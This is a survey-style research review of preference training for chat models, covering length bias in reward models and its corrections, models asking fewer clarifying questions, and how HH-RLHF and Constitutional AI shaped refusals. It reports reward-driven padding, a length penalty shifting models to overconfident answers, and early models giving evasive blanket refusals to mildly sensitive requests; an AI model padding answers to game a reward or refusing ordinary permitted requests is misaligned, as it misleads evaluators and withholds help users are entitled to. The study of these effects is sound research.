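A judge that does not favour length does not necessarily agree with people more often. On 400 comparisons with human labels, Claude agreed with people 58% of the time under simple instructions, the lowest rate of the five judges. Llama, which favoured length the most, agreed 65% of the time. When Soumik had both models analyse the answers against a list of criteria and judge each pair in both orders, each agreed with people 69.5% of the time. Under those instructions, Llama's preference for longer answers rose to +0.56, while Claude's was +0.14.

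## Whether correcting the reward shortens answers without making them worse

If a reward for length makes chat models write too much, removing that reward should shorten their answers without making them worse. If the answers get worse, some of the length was probably useful. If they stay as long as before, the length came from another part of training. Singhal and colleagues' early interventions gave different results on each dataset, but researchers have since built more precise corrections. In testing these, they measured length and overall quality, but not procedural steps.

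### Comparing quality at equal length

A judge who favours long answers will mark a corrected model down merely for writing less. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, a 2024 revision of the AlpacaEval test, uses a regression to adjust for this. In simplified form, it estimates the probability that a model's answer beats a fixed comparison model's answer as

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(\theta + \gamma d)$$

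Here $d$ is how much longer the model's answer is, $\gamma$ is the effect of length on the judge's choices, and $\theta$ is the model's advantage when the two answers are equally long. The length-controlled win rate is what the formula predicts when $d$ is zero.

Controlling for length can change a ranking. Suppose model A wins 60% of comparisons with answers 200 words longer than the comparison model's, and model B wins 55% with answers the same length as the comparison model's. If every extra 100 words adds 0.2 to the total in brackets, A's length-controlled win rate is about 50%. B's is still 55%, so B ranks first.

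Style control on Chatbot Arena applies the same idea to visitors' votes, and also adjusts for headings, lists and bold text. Lamparth and colleagues cite an analysis of those votes in which controlling for length substantially changed the models' ranking.

The adjustment does not fully remove the effect of length. In another experiment they cite, a model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the length requested in its instructions changed. The evidence is therefore stronger when a corrected model writes less and still wins without the adjustment, because any bias towards longer answers works against it.

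### Separate scores for length and quality

Another solution is to compare models whose answers have the same average length. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained many chat models with different settings, plotted each model's score against the average length of its answers, and compared the best scores at each length.

They used this method to test a reward model with two outputs, $r_Q$ for quality and $r_L$ for length. The sum of the two learns to predict people's choices in the usual way. An extra term in training separates them:

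$$|\rho(r_Q, L)| - \rho(r_L, L)$$

$L$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. Minimizing this term trains $r_L$ to follow length and $r_Q$ to be uncorrelated with it. Another term penalizes the two outputs for relying on the same internal features. The researchers then discard $r_L$ and train the chat model on $r_Q$ alone.

After correction, the correlation between reward and length in a reward model built on Vicuna-7B fell from 0.45 to −0.03, while agreement with people's choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. However, the corrected reward agreed with people on 82% of the pairs in which they preferred the longer answer and only 45% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. This gap may exist because better answers tended to be longer. Or the corrected reward may still have favored longer answers to the same question, even though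 reward and length were almost uncorrelated across all answers.

Eight college students compared chat models trained on $r_Q$ with models trained on an ordinary reward and a length penalty, at matched average lengths between 230 and 260 tokens. They preferred the $r_Q$ models at every length tested, although their instructions told them to consider brevity. A reward that ignores length evidently let the optimizer improve the content more. Because Chen and colleagues matched the lengths, this comparison doesn't show how much the correction shortens answers.

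### Corrections that depend on the question

Bu and colleagues provide that figure. They trained Vicuna-7B on WebGPT questions with several reward models, including their own version of ODIN and one trained on pairs balanced by length. Their own method keeps the length score but weights it according to the question:

$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + w(x)\, r_L(x,y)$$

The reward model learns to predict the weight $w(x)$ from the question $x$ alone. GPT-4o compared each chat model's answers with those of the model trained on the uncorrected reward.

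| Model | Mean length (tokens) | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 198 | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Uncorrected reward | 261 | – | – | – |
| Balanced pairs | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| Length weighted by question | 228 | 37% | 35% | 28% |

Reinforcement learning on the uncorrected reward made answers 63 tokens longer. With ODIN, they grew by only 8 tokens, and GPT-4o rated them almost as highly. The starting model's answers were almost as long as ODIN's but lost half of their comparisons, so most of the improvement from reinforcement learning did not depend on the extra length. This is good evidence that the uncorrected reward caused the growth and that most of the growth was unnecessary.

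ODIN nearly tied overall, but its results differed between two groups of questions. On questions for which people had chosen the longer of two answers, it lost 40% of comparisons and won 26%. On the others, it won 30% and lost 22%. Some of the length it removed was therefore probably useful, but only for some questions. The question-weighted reward kept about half of the growth in length and won more often than it lost on both groups. Balancing the pairs cut answers to well below their starting length and made them worse.

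Each row comes from a single model, compared at the same training step, so small differences between rows mean little. Bu and colleagues report that this kind of growth did not appear with every model and dataset in preliminary experiments.

The effect of length on the reward may also change as an answer gets longer. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from an answer's length alone. The predicted score rose steadily for short answers, levelled off for longer ones, and in some cases fell slightly for very long ones. A fixed penalty per token fits this pattern poorly because it is too small to cancel the bonus for adding words to a short answer and too large for long answers, where extra words no longer raise the score.

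Their method, FiMi-RM, alternates between fitting the curve to the current reward model and training that model to predict people's choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the curve. According to Lamparth and colleagues, answers got shorter and length-controlled win rates rose in all seven reported settings, but the results include no estimate of uncertainty. They suggest that removing the reward for length need not reduce quality, but they rely on the imperfect length adjustment.

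### Rewritten pairs

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, tried to separate length from content in a reward model's training data. They used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite answers from 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. Some rewrites kept the meaning but changed the length, for example by adding or cutting filler. Others kept the length but changed the content, for example by removing details or substituting different information.

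The researchers used the rewrites that kept the meaning to find pairs in which length had decided the reward model's choice. If a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, but switches to B when A is cut to B's length with its meaning intact, it was probably responding to length. The researchers counted a pair as biased when more than half of the rewrites reversed the choice, and 47% of pairs were biased by this measure. The figure would probably be lower for ordinary preference data, because they had selected only pairs in which the longer answer won.

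For each biased pair, the researchers trained the reward model to prefer B to the shortened A. They also trained it to prefer original answers to rewrites of the same length with worse content. The correction therefore removes the reward for extra words and adds one for information, which can include the specific details that make instructions usable. But the new preference for B comes from a reward model's reversed choice, not from a person. If shortening A removed something useful, the reward model learns the wrong preference from that pair.

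The researchers then used PPO to train a chat model based on OpenLLaMA-3B. The table gives its average answer length in characters and its win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval.

| Model | Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 1,385 | 9.9% | 8.5% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2,061 | 25.7% | 17.0% |
| PPO, uncorrected reward | 2,048 | 28.5% | 19.0% |
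| PPO, ODIN | 1,026 | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| PPO, rewritten pairs | 1,118 | 32.6% | 37.2% |

The model trained with rewritten pairs wrote answers 45% shorter than the uncorrected model's and won more often, even without length control. Controlling for length widens the gap between the two from 4 points to 18 but doesn't change the ranking of the five models.

However, PPO with the uncorrected reward did not lengthen the answers, which had already grown by about half during supervised fine-tuning. The corrected reward therefore removed length that the model had learned from example answers rather than from PPO. This supports the third explanation for where the length came from.

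The size of the improvement is surprising because the corrected reward model was not very accurate. On RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs, it scored the better answer higher in 50.6% of cases, compared with 48.6% for the uncorrected model and 50% for guessing. On Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a much shorter answer, the correction raised accuracy from 25% to 49%. The model no longer consistently favored the longer answer, but it was no better than chance at identifying when the shorter one was better. The result needs to be repeated with a more accurate reward model.

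ODIN did much worse here than in the experiment by Bu and colleagues and fell below the supervised model. Lamparth and colleagues point out that Kim and colleagues may not have reproduced the method successfully.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested a simpler correction on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through the company's own instruction tuning. They trained it with GRPO on general user requests, using a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and subtracted a fixed amount for each token:

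$$r(x,y) - \lambda\cdot\frac{\text{tokens in } y}{100}$$

The researchers set the length penalty λ to 0, 4 or 8. At 8, every extra 100 tokens lowered the reward by 8 points. They ran the training four times at each setting, with different random seeds.

The researchers then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer choices. For each TriviaQA answer, the models also gave a probability that it was right. The calibration error in the table measures the gap between these probabilities and actual accuracy.

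| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Without a penalty, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens and barely changed TriviaQA accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the changes described next. With λ at 4, answers were about as long as before training, and the drop in accuracy was small enough to be chance. With λ at 8, answers were much shorter than before training and TriviaQA accuracy had fallen by 15 points, although the 95% interval for that accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. MMLU accuracy did not fall, so the damage would not have shown up on a multiple-choice test alone.

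Lamparth and colleagues call this effect "reward bias substitution". When extra length no longer raises the reward, the optimizer relies more on other features that do. Reward models tend to score confident answers higher, and qualifications add length, so a length penalty further favors answers that leave them out.

This explanation fits the rise in confidence, but that rise was small. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, overconfidence (the gap between average confidence and accuracy) grew by 19 points, 15 of which came from lower accuracy. The researchers did not measure whether the reward model's higher scores for confident answers drove the change, and they tested only one chat model, one reward model and one training dataset. Measures of sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion, did not change significantly.

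The fall in accuracy also doesn't show that the removed text was useful. A trivia answer needs only a few words, so the model didn't become less accurate for lack of room to explain. A length penalty can evidently damage a model in ways that have little to do with the value of the text it removes.

### Why a fixed test set can miss the problem

Developers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, to see whether its scores still correlate with length and are still higher for the preferred answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the pressure to another feature or makes answers worse, even if the testers know the real quality of every answer in the set.

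Their proof uses a simple model in which the reward is the sum of three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The correction removes length from the sum. In the fixed test set, the three features are unrelated. The effect on the trained chat model depends on how the features go together in the answers it wrote before training:

$$\text{change in quality} = -\frac{\text{Cov}(\text{length},\ \text{quality})}{\beta}$$

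$$\text{change in confidence} = -\frac{\text{Cov}(\text{length},\ \text{confidence})}{\beta}$$

The covariance, Cov, is positive when two features tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Removing the reward for length improves quality if a chat model's longer answers are usually worse, and lowers it if they are usually better. If the longer answers contain more hedging, removing the reward raises stated confidence. The same correction to the same reward model can therefore help one chat model and harm another, while every score on the test set stays the same.

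These formulas assume that the features follow bell curves, so they are not exact for real models, but they may explain why results differ so much between experiments. The supervised model that Kim and colleagues used may have padded its answers, in which case rewarding brevity would improve them.

Lamparth and colleagues found a similar problem with a published correction that subtracts from each answer's score the average score for answers of about the same length. They used five reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to each question. With all answers pooled, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same question, which are the ones a reward model chooses between, the average strength of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12. Three reward models that had preferred longer answers preferred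 shorter ones after the correction. With another reward model, the share of chosen answers to maths problems that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

A different correction, from *One Bias After Another*, did better. It removes the direction in a reward model's internal representation that best separates long answers from short ones. Answers chosen with the correction had length-controlled win rates of 51.5% to 54.4% against answers chosen without it for four of the five reward models, and 46.2% for the fifth.

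To show that a correction works, researchers need to compare answers from chat models trained with and without it, measuring both quality and other features that the reward might favour, such as confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works and found that none reported enough of this evidence. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the drop appeared only in the new tests. Another twelve, including ODIN, FiMi-RM and the rewritten pairs, reported better quality but did not measure enough of the other features. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a trained model's answers.

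A method that doesn't meet this demanding standard may still work. The missing evidence also matters more for claims about quality than for claims about length, because when two training runs differ only in the reward and one produces shorter answers, the reward caused the difference in length, even if the answers also changed in other ways.

### What the removed text contained

Correcting the reward can show that preference training caused excess length only if that training made answers longer. It did so in the experiment by Bu and colleagues and in the Qwen3 runs by Li and colleagues. In the Qwen3 runs, a correction prevented almost all of the growth, and the larger model's score still improved. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Lamparth and colleagues, answers grew little or not at all. The reward can therefore cause excess length but does not always do so, and much of a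 long answer's length may come from earlier training.

None of these experiments counted procedural steps or checked whether instructions still worked after the correction. A shorter answer about the kettle might have lost a paragraph on the chemistry of limescale, or the proportions and the waiting time. Average length does not distinguish these cases, and an overall win rate would do so only if the judge detected the missing details. Researchers could settle the question by applying the check from *How2Everything* to the same chat model trained with and without a correction.

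## Whether preference training makes models answer rather than ask for details

"Detail-seeking" can also mean asking the user for missing details. Someone who types "How do I descale my machine?" may mean a coffee machine or a washing machine. A chat model can ask which one. It can also assume one and answer briefly: "Assuming you mean a coffee machine, run descaling solution through it, then two tanks of clean water." Or it can give separate instructions for coffee machines, washing machines and dishwashers.

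If preference training discourages models from asking questions, it might also lengthen their responses, since they may give long, structured answers instead. Models trained on ordinary preference data ask somewhat fewer follow-up questions, although the evidence comes mostly from emotional support conversations. Training that rewards questions makes models ask more. Whether asking less makes answers longer is largely untested.

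### Why comparing single answers can penalize a question

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that models answer rather than ask because of how preferences are usually collected. Annotators read a conversation and rank several candidates for the model's next message. They can see that a clarifying question leaves the user without an answer and with another message to write, but they never see the better answer that would have followed. In one of the paper's examples, the word "football" could mean two different sports, and GPT-4 and Gemini both assumed one meaning and answered.

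An annotator with a washing machine would notice that an answer about coffee machines is useless. But annotators judging someone else's request have no particular machine in mind, and may see nothing wrong with a model guessing that the user means a coffee machine. An answer that covers every machine is the safest choice, because it contains what each user needs. A reward model trained on such choices would score clarifying questions low even if users would have preferred them. Zhang and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation, so it needs evidence from trained models and the preference data.

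### What happened to questions during training

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) counted three things people do in conversation to make sure they understand each other. A clarifying question checks the meaning of something already said, as in "did you mean...?" A follow-up question asks for more information about what was said. An acknowledgement, such as "I see", signals understanding, and they counted it only if the message did nothing else.

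The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections of human dialogue: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. Each time it was the supporter's, teacher's or persuader's turn, a model received the conversation so far and wrote the next message. GPT-4 then classified the messages. The table shows the percentage of GPT-3.5's messages that were of each kind, and the same percentages for the people in the original conversations.

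| | GPT-3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support: follow-up questions | 10.8 | 27.9 |
| Emotional support: clarifying questions | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| English lessons: follow-up questions | 11.6 | 12.0 |
| English lessons: clarifying questions | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Persuasion: follow-up questions | 1.7 | 8.2 |
| Persuasion: clarifying questions | 0.0 | 0.3 |

GPT-3.5 asked almost no clarifying questions. It also asked far fewer follow-up questions than people did, except in the English lessons, where the rates were nearly equal. The paper reports an average shortfall of 64%, but the three shortfalls in its table average 48%. In one conversation, a person leaving for a new job was sad that their friends at work were upset about it. The human supporter asked whether the person was happy about the new job, while GPT-3.5 offered reassurance and general advice.

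This comparison doesn't show which stage of training is responsible, so Shaikh and colleagues also tested open models on the emotional support conversations before and after preference training. They trained Mistral 7B themselves, using synthetic preference data for the DPO stage. Another group had trained the Llama 7B models on human feedback. The figures are again percentages of messages.

| | Follow-up questions | Clarifying questions | Acknowledgements |
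|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, supervised fine-tuning | 20.0 | 0.5 | 12.1 |
| Mistral, then DPO | 16.0 | 0.9 | 19.1 |
| Llama, pretrained only | 15.6 | 3.0 | 15.3 |
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 15.2 | 2.2 | 16.7 |
| Llama, then DPO | 11.2 | 2.1 | 16.1 |
| Llama, then PPO | 12.1 | 2.6 | 14.1 |

The rate of follow-up questions fell by a fifth to a quarter in all three preference-trained models. For Mistral, the 95% intervals before and after DPO overlap, so that result is weak evidence by itself, but chance is a less likely explanation because the rate fell across models and algorithms. Supervised fine-tuning had barely changed the rate for Llama.

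Clarifying questions, which are closer to asking which machine the user has, became slightly rarer in Llama after DPO and more common in the other two models. The paper says that all its experiments showed decreases in these acts, but its tables don't support that for clarifying questions or acknowledgements. Clarifying questions were also so rare that the rates for Mistral represent about ten messages or fewer.

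The clearest deterioration was in timing. Shaikh and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to measure whether a model asked questions at the same points as the human supporter. Two counsellors who independently continued the same conversations scored 0.36 on follow-up questions. Llama scored 0.19 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.12 after DPO and 0.13 after PPO. Over the course of Mistral's DPO training, agreement fell steadily for all three acts, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89. These correlations do not measure how often the model asked.

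When a prompt told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions, its rate of follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42%, well above the human rate. Its agreement with people on when to ask follow-up questions rose only from 0.12 to 0.26, and its agreement on when to ask clarifying questions was slightly worse than chance.

The results are good evidence that ordinary preference training can reduce follow-up questions, but weak evidence about how often models ask for details before giving instructions, because they concern emotional support. A supporter's questions are part of the help, but someone with a practical problem, such as descaling a machine, may find questions an obstacle.

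### Whether annotators dislike questions

The data that Shaikh and colleagues used for Mistral's DPO stage contained a small bias against questions. A question appeared in 13.8% of preferred answers and 18.4% of rejected ones. These figures include every kind of question and don't adjust for length or quality.

After adjusting for length, Movva and colleagues found a mild preference for direct advice in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences on helpfulness and harmlessness. Answers that gave direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question had a win rate 7 points higher (about 53.5% to 46.5%). Optimization can amplify mild preferences, as it does with length. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on this data might learn to avoid any sign of uncertainty, when the annotators only wanted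 a helpful answer where one was possible.

They also used a language model to check five of the datasets for the same features, including whether an answer offers suggestions without asking a clarifying question. Many preferences differed in size or direction between datasets. Preferences about asking questions were similarly mixed among the features they found separately in each dataset.

| Data | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
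|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions | +7% |
| HH-RLHF | Avoids generic "tell me more" questions | +4% |
| HH-RLHF | Asks the user "why" | +4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers at once, without clarifying questions | −3% |
| Chatbot Arena | Clarifying questions, context or caveats before the answer | −4% |
| PRISM | Follow-up question to clarify or elaborate | −5% |
| Reddit | No follow-up questions | −9% |
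| Tülu 3 | Asks for clarification when information is missing | +4% |

The smaller effects may be due to chance, and the two Chatbot Arena results are in opposite directions. Reddit users seem to have preferred comments that asked questions. HH-RLHF annotators may have disliked vague questions more than questions in general, since they slightly favoured a feature that included well-aimed clarifying questions. The Llama models in Shaikh and colleagues' experiments were trained on both HH-RLHF and Reddit votes, so the two preferences may have partly cancelled out.

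### Training models to ask

If single-turn comparisons discourage questions, labels based on the whole exchange should encourage them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with factual questions from Google searches, many of which have more than one correct answer depending on what the person meant. For each question, they created one simulated user per correct answer. If the model asked a clarifying question, each user replied according to the answer they wanted, and the model then gave its final answer. The score for a first message $m$ was the share of the $k$ users who ended up with the right one:

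$$\text{score}(m) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\text{user } i \text{ gets the answer they wanted}]$$

If one user has a coffee machine and another has a washing machine, guessing "coffee machine" scores at most 0.5, while asking a question scores 1 if the model then answers both users correctly. If both have coffee machines, a correct guess and a question each score 1, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the direct answer. The label therefore penalizes unnecessary questions as well as wrong assumptions.

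They used these scores to make preference pairs and trained three small models with DPO. The table gives F1, a score out of 100 for how well the final answers matched what the users wanted. For models that could choose whether to ask, the figure in brackets is how often they asked.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, supervised only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
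| Always asks, DPO with single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, DPO with simulated outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Can choose, supervised only | 21.3 (12%) | 28.2 (40%) | 20.3 (43%) |
| Can choose, DPO with simulated outcomes | 24.3 (56%) | 29.1 (57%) | 24.6 (61%) |

DPO made all three models ask more often when they could choose whether to ask, although it reduced follow-up questions in the experiments by Shaikh and colleagues. The tasks differ, but the algorithm evidently doesn't make models ask less by itself. The labels also affected how useful the questions were. Ranking the same candidate questions by simulated outcomes gave F1 scores 4 to 6 points higher than ranking them with a reward model trained on more than 3.8 million single-turn comparisons.

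The models were still poor at judging when to ask. Llama 2's decisions matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often at random. The measured benefit of asking may also be too large, because the simulated user knew the right answer. The researchers discarded replies that stated it, but others may have contained hints. Always asking raised Llama 2's F1 from 25 to 38 even on unambiguous questions.

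*CollabLLM* (2025) applies the same idea to longer conversations. It simulates how a conversation might continue after each possible response, then rewards the response based on how well the whole conversation serves the user's goal. A question can therefore receive a high reward even if it contains none of the answer.

*STaR-GATE* teaches models to ask without using preference pairs. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, had Mistral-7B-Instruct talk to a second model that played a person with an invented background, such as the owner of a small bistro in Brooklyn. The requests were everyday ones, for example how to prepare for a job interview. GPT-4, which could see the person's background, wrote an ideal answer $g$ to each request $t$. The researchers simulated ten conversations for each pairing of a person and a request, and kept the conversation $s$ that maximized

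$$\log p_{\text{base}}(g \mid t, s)$$

This is the log probability that the original model would write the ideal answer after that conversation. Questions that drew out relevant facts about the person made the ideal answer more likely, so the researchers fine-tuned the model on those questions and on the answers it generated after them. After two rounds of fine-tuning, GPT-4 rated the new model's final answers above the original model's on 72% of test requests.

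Better questions explain only part of this gain. When the original model wrote the final answers using the new model's conversations, its win rate was 57% after two rounds and 50% after three. The new model had also learned to use what the person told it. A version trained only on questions lost the ability to answer, and its win rate fell with each round. Rewarding questions too narrowly can therefore produce a model that keeps asking and never gives the instructions.

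Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, used reinforcement learning to train a model that makes bookings. At each step, the model can ask a question, reply to the user or call a booking tool. Its reward has two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{clarify}}$$

The reward has two parts. The first gives full credit if the model writes private reasoning followed by a marked clarifying question, and partial credit if only one is present. For the second, a language model grades the question on qualities such as relevance, clarity and whether it narrows down the uncertainty. Neither part depends on whether the booking succeeds, but the success rate on a standard set of booking conversations rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4's 44.1%. Acikgoz and colleagues report that conversations did not get longer. They built the training data from the same collection of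 booking conversations and added ambiguities that only a question could resolve, so the result may not carry over to requests where a sensible guess is enough.

### Whether fewer questions mean longer answers

A model that doesn't ask which machine the user has might instead cover all of them, but it can also guess and answer briefly. Herlihy and colleagues observed wrong guesses as well as long, hedged answers.

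In the Mistral results, follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16% of messages after DPO, while acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%. Acknowledgements only signal understanding, so they are usually short, and the results therefore don't suggest that the model simply replaced questions with longer answers. Asking fewer questions also can't explain long answers to clear requests. For example, a model has nothing to clarify when asked who discovered penicillin, but it may still add the history of antibiotics.

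Preference training on the same judgements could also make models ask fewer questions and write longer answers without either change causing the other. An annotator who values completeness may prefer an answer over a clarifying question, and a fuller answer over a shorter one. The 7-point preference for direct advice in HH-RLHF was measured with length held constant, which suggests that the dislike of questions is at least partly separate from a liking for long answers.

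To test whether preference training makes models answer rather than ask for details, researchers would have to measure how often the same models ask questions and how long their answers are, before and after training. Singhal and colleagues measured length but not questions, and Shaikh and colleagues measured questions but not length. The factual answers in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues were only a few words long, so they could not get much longer. YapBench includes vague prompts, but its score does not measure whether the model asked anything.

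A better test would label responses to requests for instructions in the two ways Zhang and colleagues compared, single-turn and outcome-based. If models cover every interpretation of a request because they don't ask which one the user means, outcome-based training should shorten their answers to ambiguous requests without much changing the length of their answers to clear ones.

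## How human feedback treats refusals and detailed answers to harmful requests

Developers want human feedback to make models both helpful and harmless, and these aims conflict when a request is harmful. A reward for complete, concrete answers favours giving usable instructions, while a reward for harmlessness favours refusing, even in one line. How the model responds depends largely on how much of each kind of judgement goes into training. Almost all the evidence on this conflict concerns refusals and ratings of harm rather than procedural steps.

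### Separate judgements of help and harm

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For the helpfulness data, paid workers asked a model for advice or help with a task, and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. For the harmlessness data, workers tried to provoke the model into harmful answers and chose the more harmful one, which counted as the worse answer in training. The HH-RLHF dataset contains both sets of data.

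The researchers trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of harmlessness data from zero to 100% in steps of ten points. A reward model trained on only one kind of data scored far below chance on the other. One trained only on helpfulness data therefore tended to prefer the answers that workers had called more harmful. Reward models trained on a mixture could do well on both. The researchers suggest that these models learn to recognize the kind of request and score the answer accordingly. Larger models did this better. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness data from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model but only 1.5% in the largest.

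The balance of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts during reinforcement learning also affects how models handle sensitive requests. Some early chat models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who had expressed mild displeasure. Bai and colleagues think this happened because harmlessness is easier to learn than helpfulness. A model can get a very good harmlessness score by recognizing a harmful request and replying "I can't answer that", but being helpful requires a different answer every time. Training had pushed harmlessness scores to the top of the range in the workers' data, while helpfulness could still improve. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. By changing the balance, the researchers could produce models that avoided sensitive topics or models that almost always engaged with them.

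The data collection method made evasion more likely. Workers continued each conversation from the more harmful answer, so the conversations got worse as they went on. The data therefore contained few good replies to harmful requests, such as ones that explain the problem or try to talk the user out of it, and the reward model learned what to avoid but not what to do instead.

In their three most confident mistakes on a separate set of comparisons, the same reward models scored a thorough but misleading answer higher than an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the question was how American presidential elections work, and the higher-scoring answer explained the process at length with subtle errors. The researchers had written that answer themselves, so it may have been unlike anything in the training data.

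### From evasion to explained objections

Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, tried to train a model that would still refuse harmful requests but explain why. They said the earlier evasiveness arose because their workers had rewarded it.

Constitutional AI replaces human judgements of harm with a model's judgements, guided by 16 written principles. In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful prompt, criticizes its answer according to one of the principles, and rewrites it. The researchers then fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the less harmful one. The researchers train a reward model on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness, then use it for reinforcement learning as usual.

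The researchers scored up to four successive rewrites with reward models trained on human judgements. The harmlessness score rose with each rewrite while the helpfulness score fell, so a reward for helpfulness alone favoured the original, more harmful answers. Adding harmlessness judgements to the helpfulness data was enough to reverse this, and a reward model trained on both gave the rewrites higher scores.

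In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The first answer gives 94 words of practical advice. The first rewrite objects to theft and suggests only legal alternatives, namely food banks and assistance programmes. At 37 words, it is much shorter than the first answer but much longer than "I can't answer that".

The researchers describe the final model as virtually never evasive. Part of its advantage in human comparisons came from new instructions for workers to prefer an explained objection to an evasive reply if both were equally harmless. Under these instructions, the harmlessness ratings of the model trained on the older human data fell late in training, probably because it had become more evasive, which had earned a high reward under the old instructions.

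Too much training on the new reward also made some models overly harsh or led them to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model said no and then continued for about 100 words, including reassurance and an offer to listen. Training against evasion can evidently make a refusal longer without adding any instructions. These are only examples, though, since the main results of both papers concern people's preferences and ratings of harm rather than answer length.

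When the judging model reasoned before choosing, it was nearly certain of almost every choice, and training on those labels led to more extreme replies. The researchers got better results by limiting the label probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.4 points, compared with 4.6 for a 99% preference.

### How different groups judge refusals

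Movva and colleagues found that preferences about refusals differ across the datasets developers use for preference training. They held response length constant, as they did for their results on actionable steps.

| Data | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31% | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay and descriptions | −14% | 9% |
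| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14% | 9% |
| PRISM | Declines to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14% | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8% | 23% |
| PRISM | Answers a question about abortion with substantive information | +11% | 4% |

After adjusting for length, a refusal in Chatbot Arena wins only about 34.5% of the time against an answer that doesn't refuse, so users can't simply be objecting to how short refusals are. This effect is larger than the 19% gain for Markdown formatting. When Movva and colleagues examined the pairs with the highest values for the refusal feature, they found many correct refusals of toxic requests, often paired with unsafe answers that users had preferred.

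HH-RLHF favours refusals, but its judges had a different task from Chatbot Arena's. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for whichever answer they like, often on their own requests. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic instructed workers to write harmful requests and then identify the more harmful answer. The difference between the datasets may therefore reflect what people were asked to judge more than how much they care about harm.

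PRISM's results mostly concern refusals on controversial topics, which differ from refusals of harmful requests because explaining a controversy is seldom dangerous. Its annotators disliked both models that would not give an opinion and models that took a firm side. They preferred informative answers with a neutral tone. Developers can learn little about refusals from Community Alignment, because its answers seldom differed in whether they addressed the request.

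Developers often mix such datasets, and a simple calculation shows how much the proportions could matter. Suppose a fraction $w$ of the comparisons on harmful requests comes from Chatbot Arena and the rest from HH-RLHF, and the reward model can't tell them apart. Judges prefer a refusal 34.5% of the time in the first dataset and 57% in the second, so the overall rate is

$$P(\text{refusal preferred}) = 0.345\,w + 0.57\,(1-w)$$

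The rate is 50% when $w$ is about 0.31. With more Chatbot Arena data than that, the reward favours answering the harmful request.

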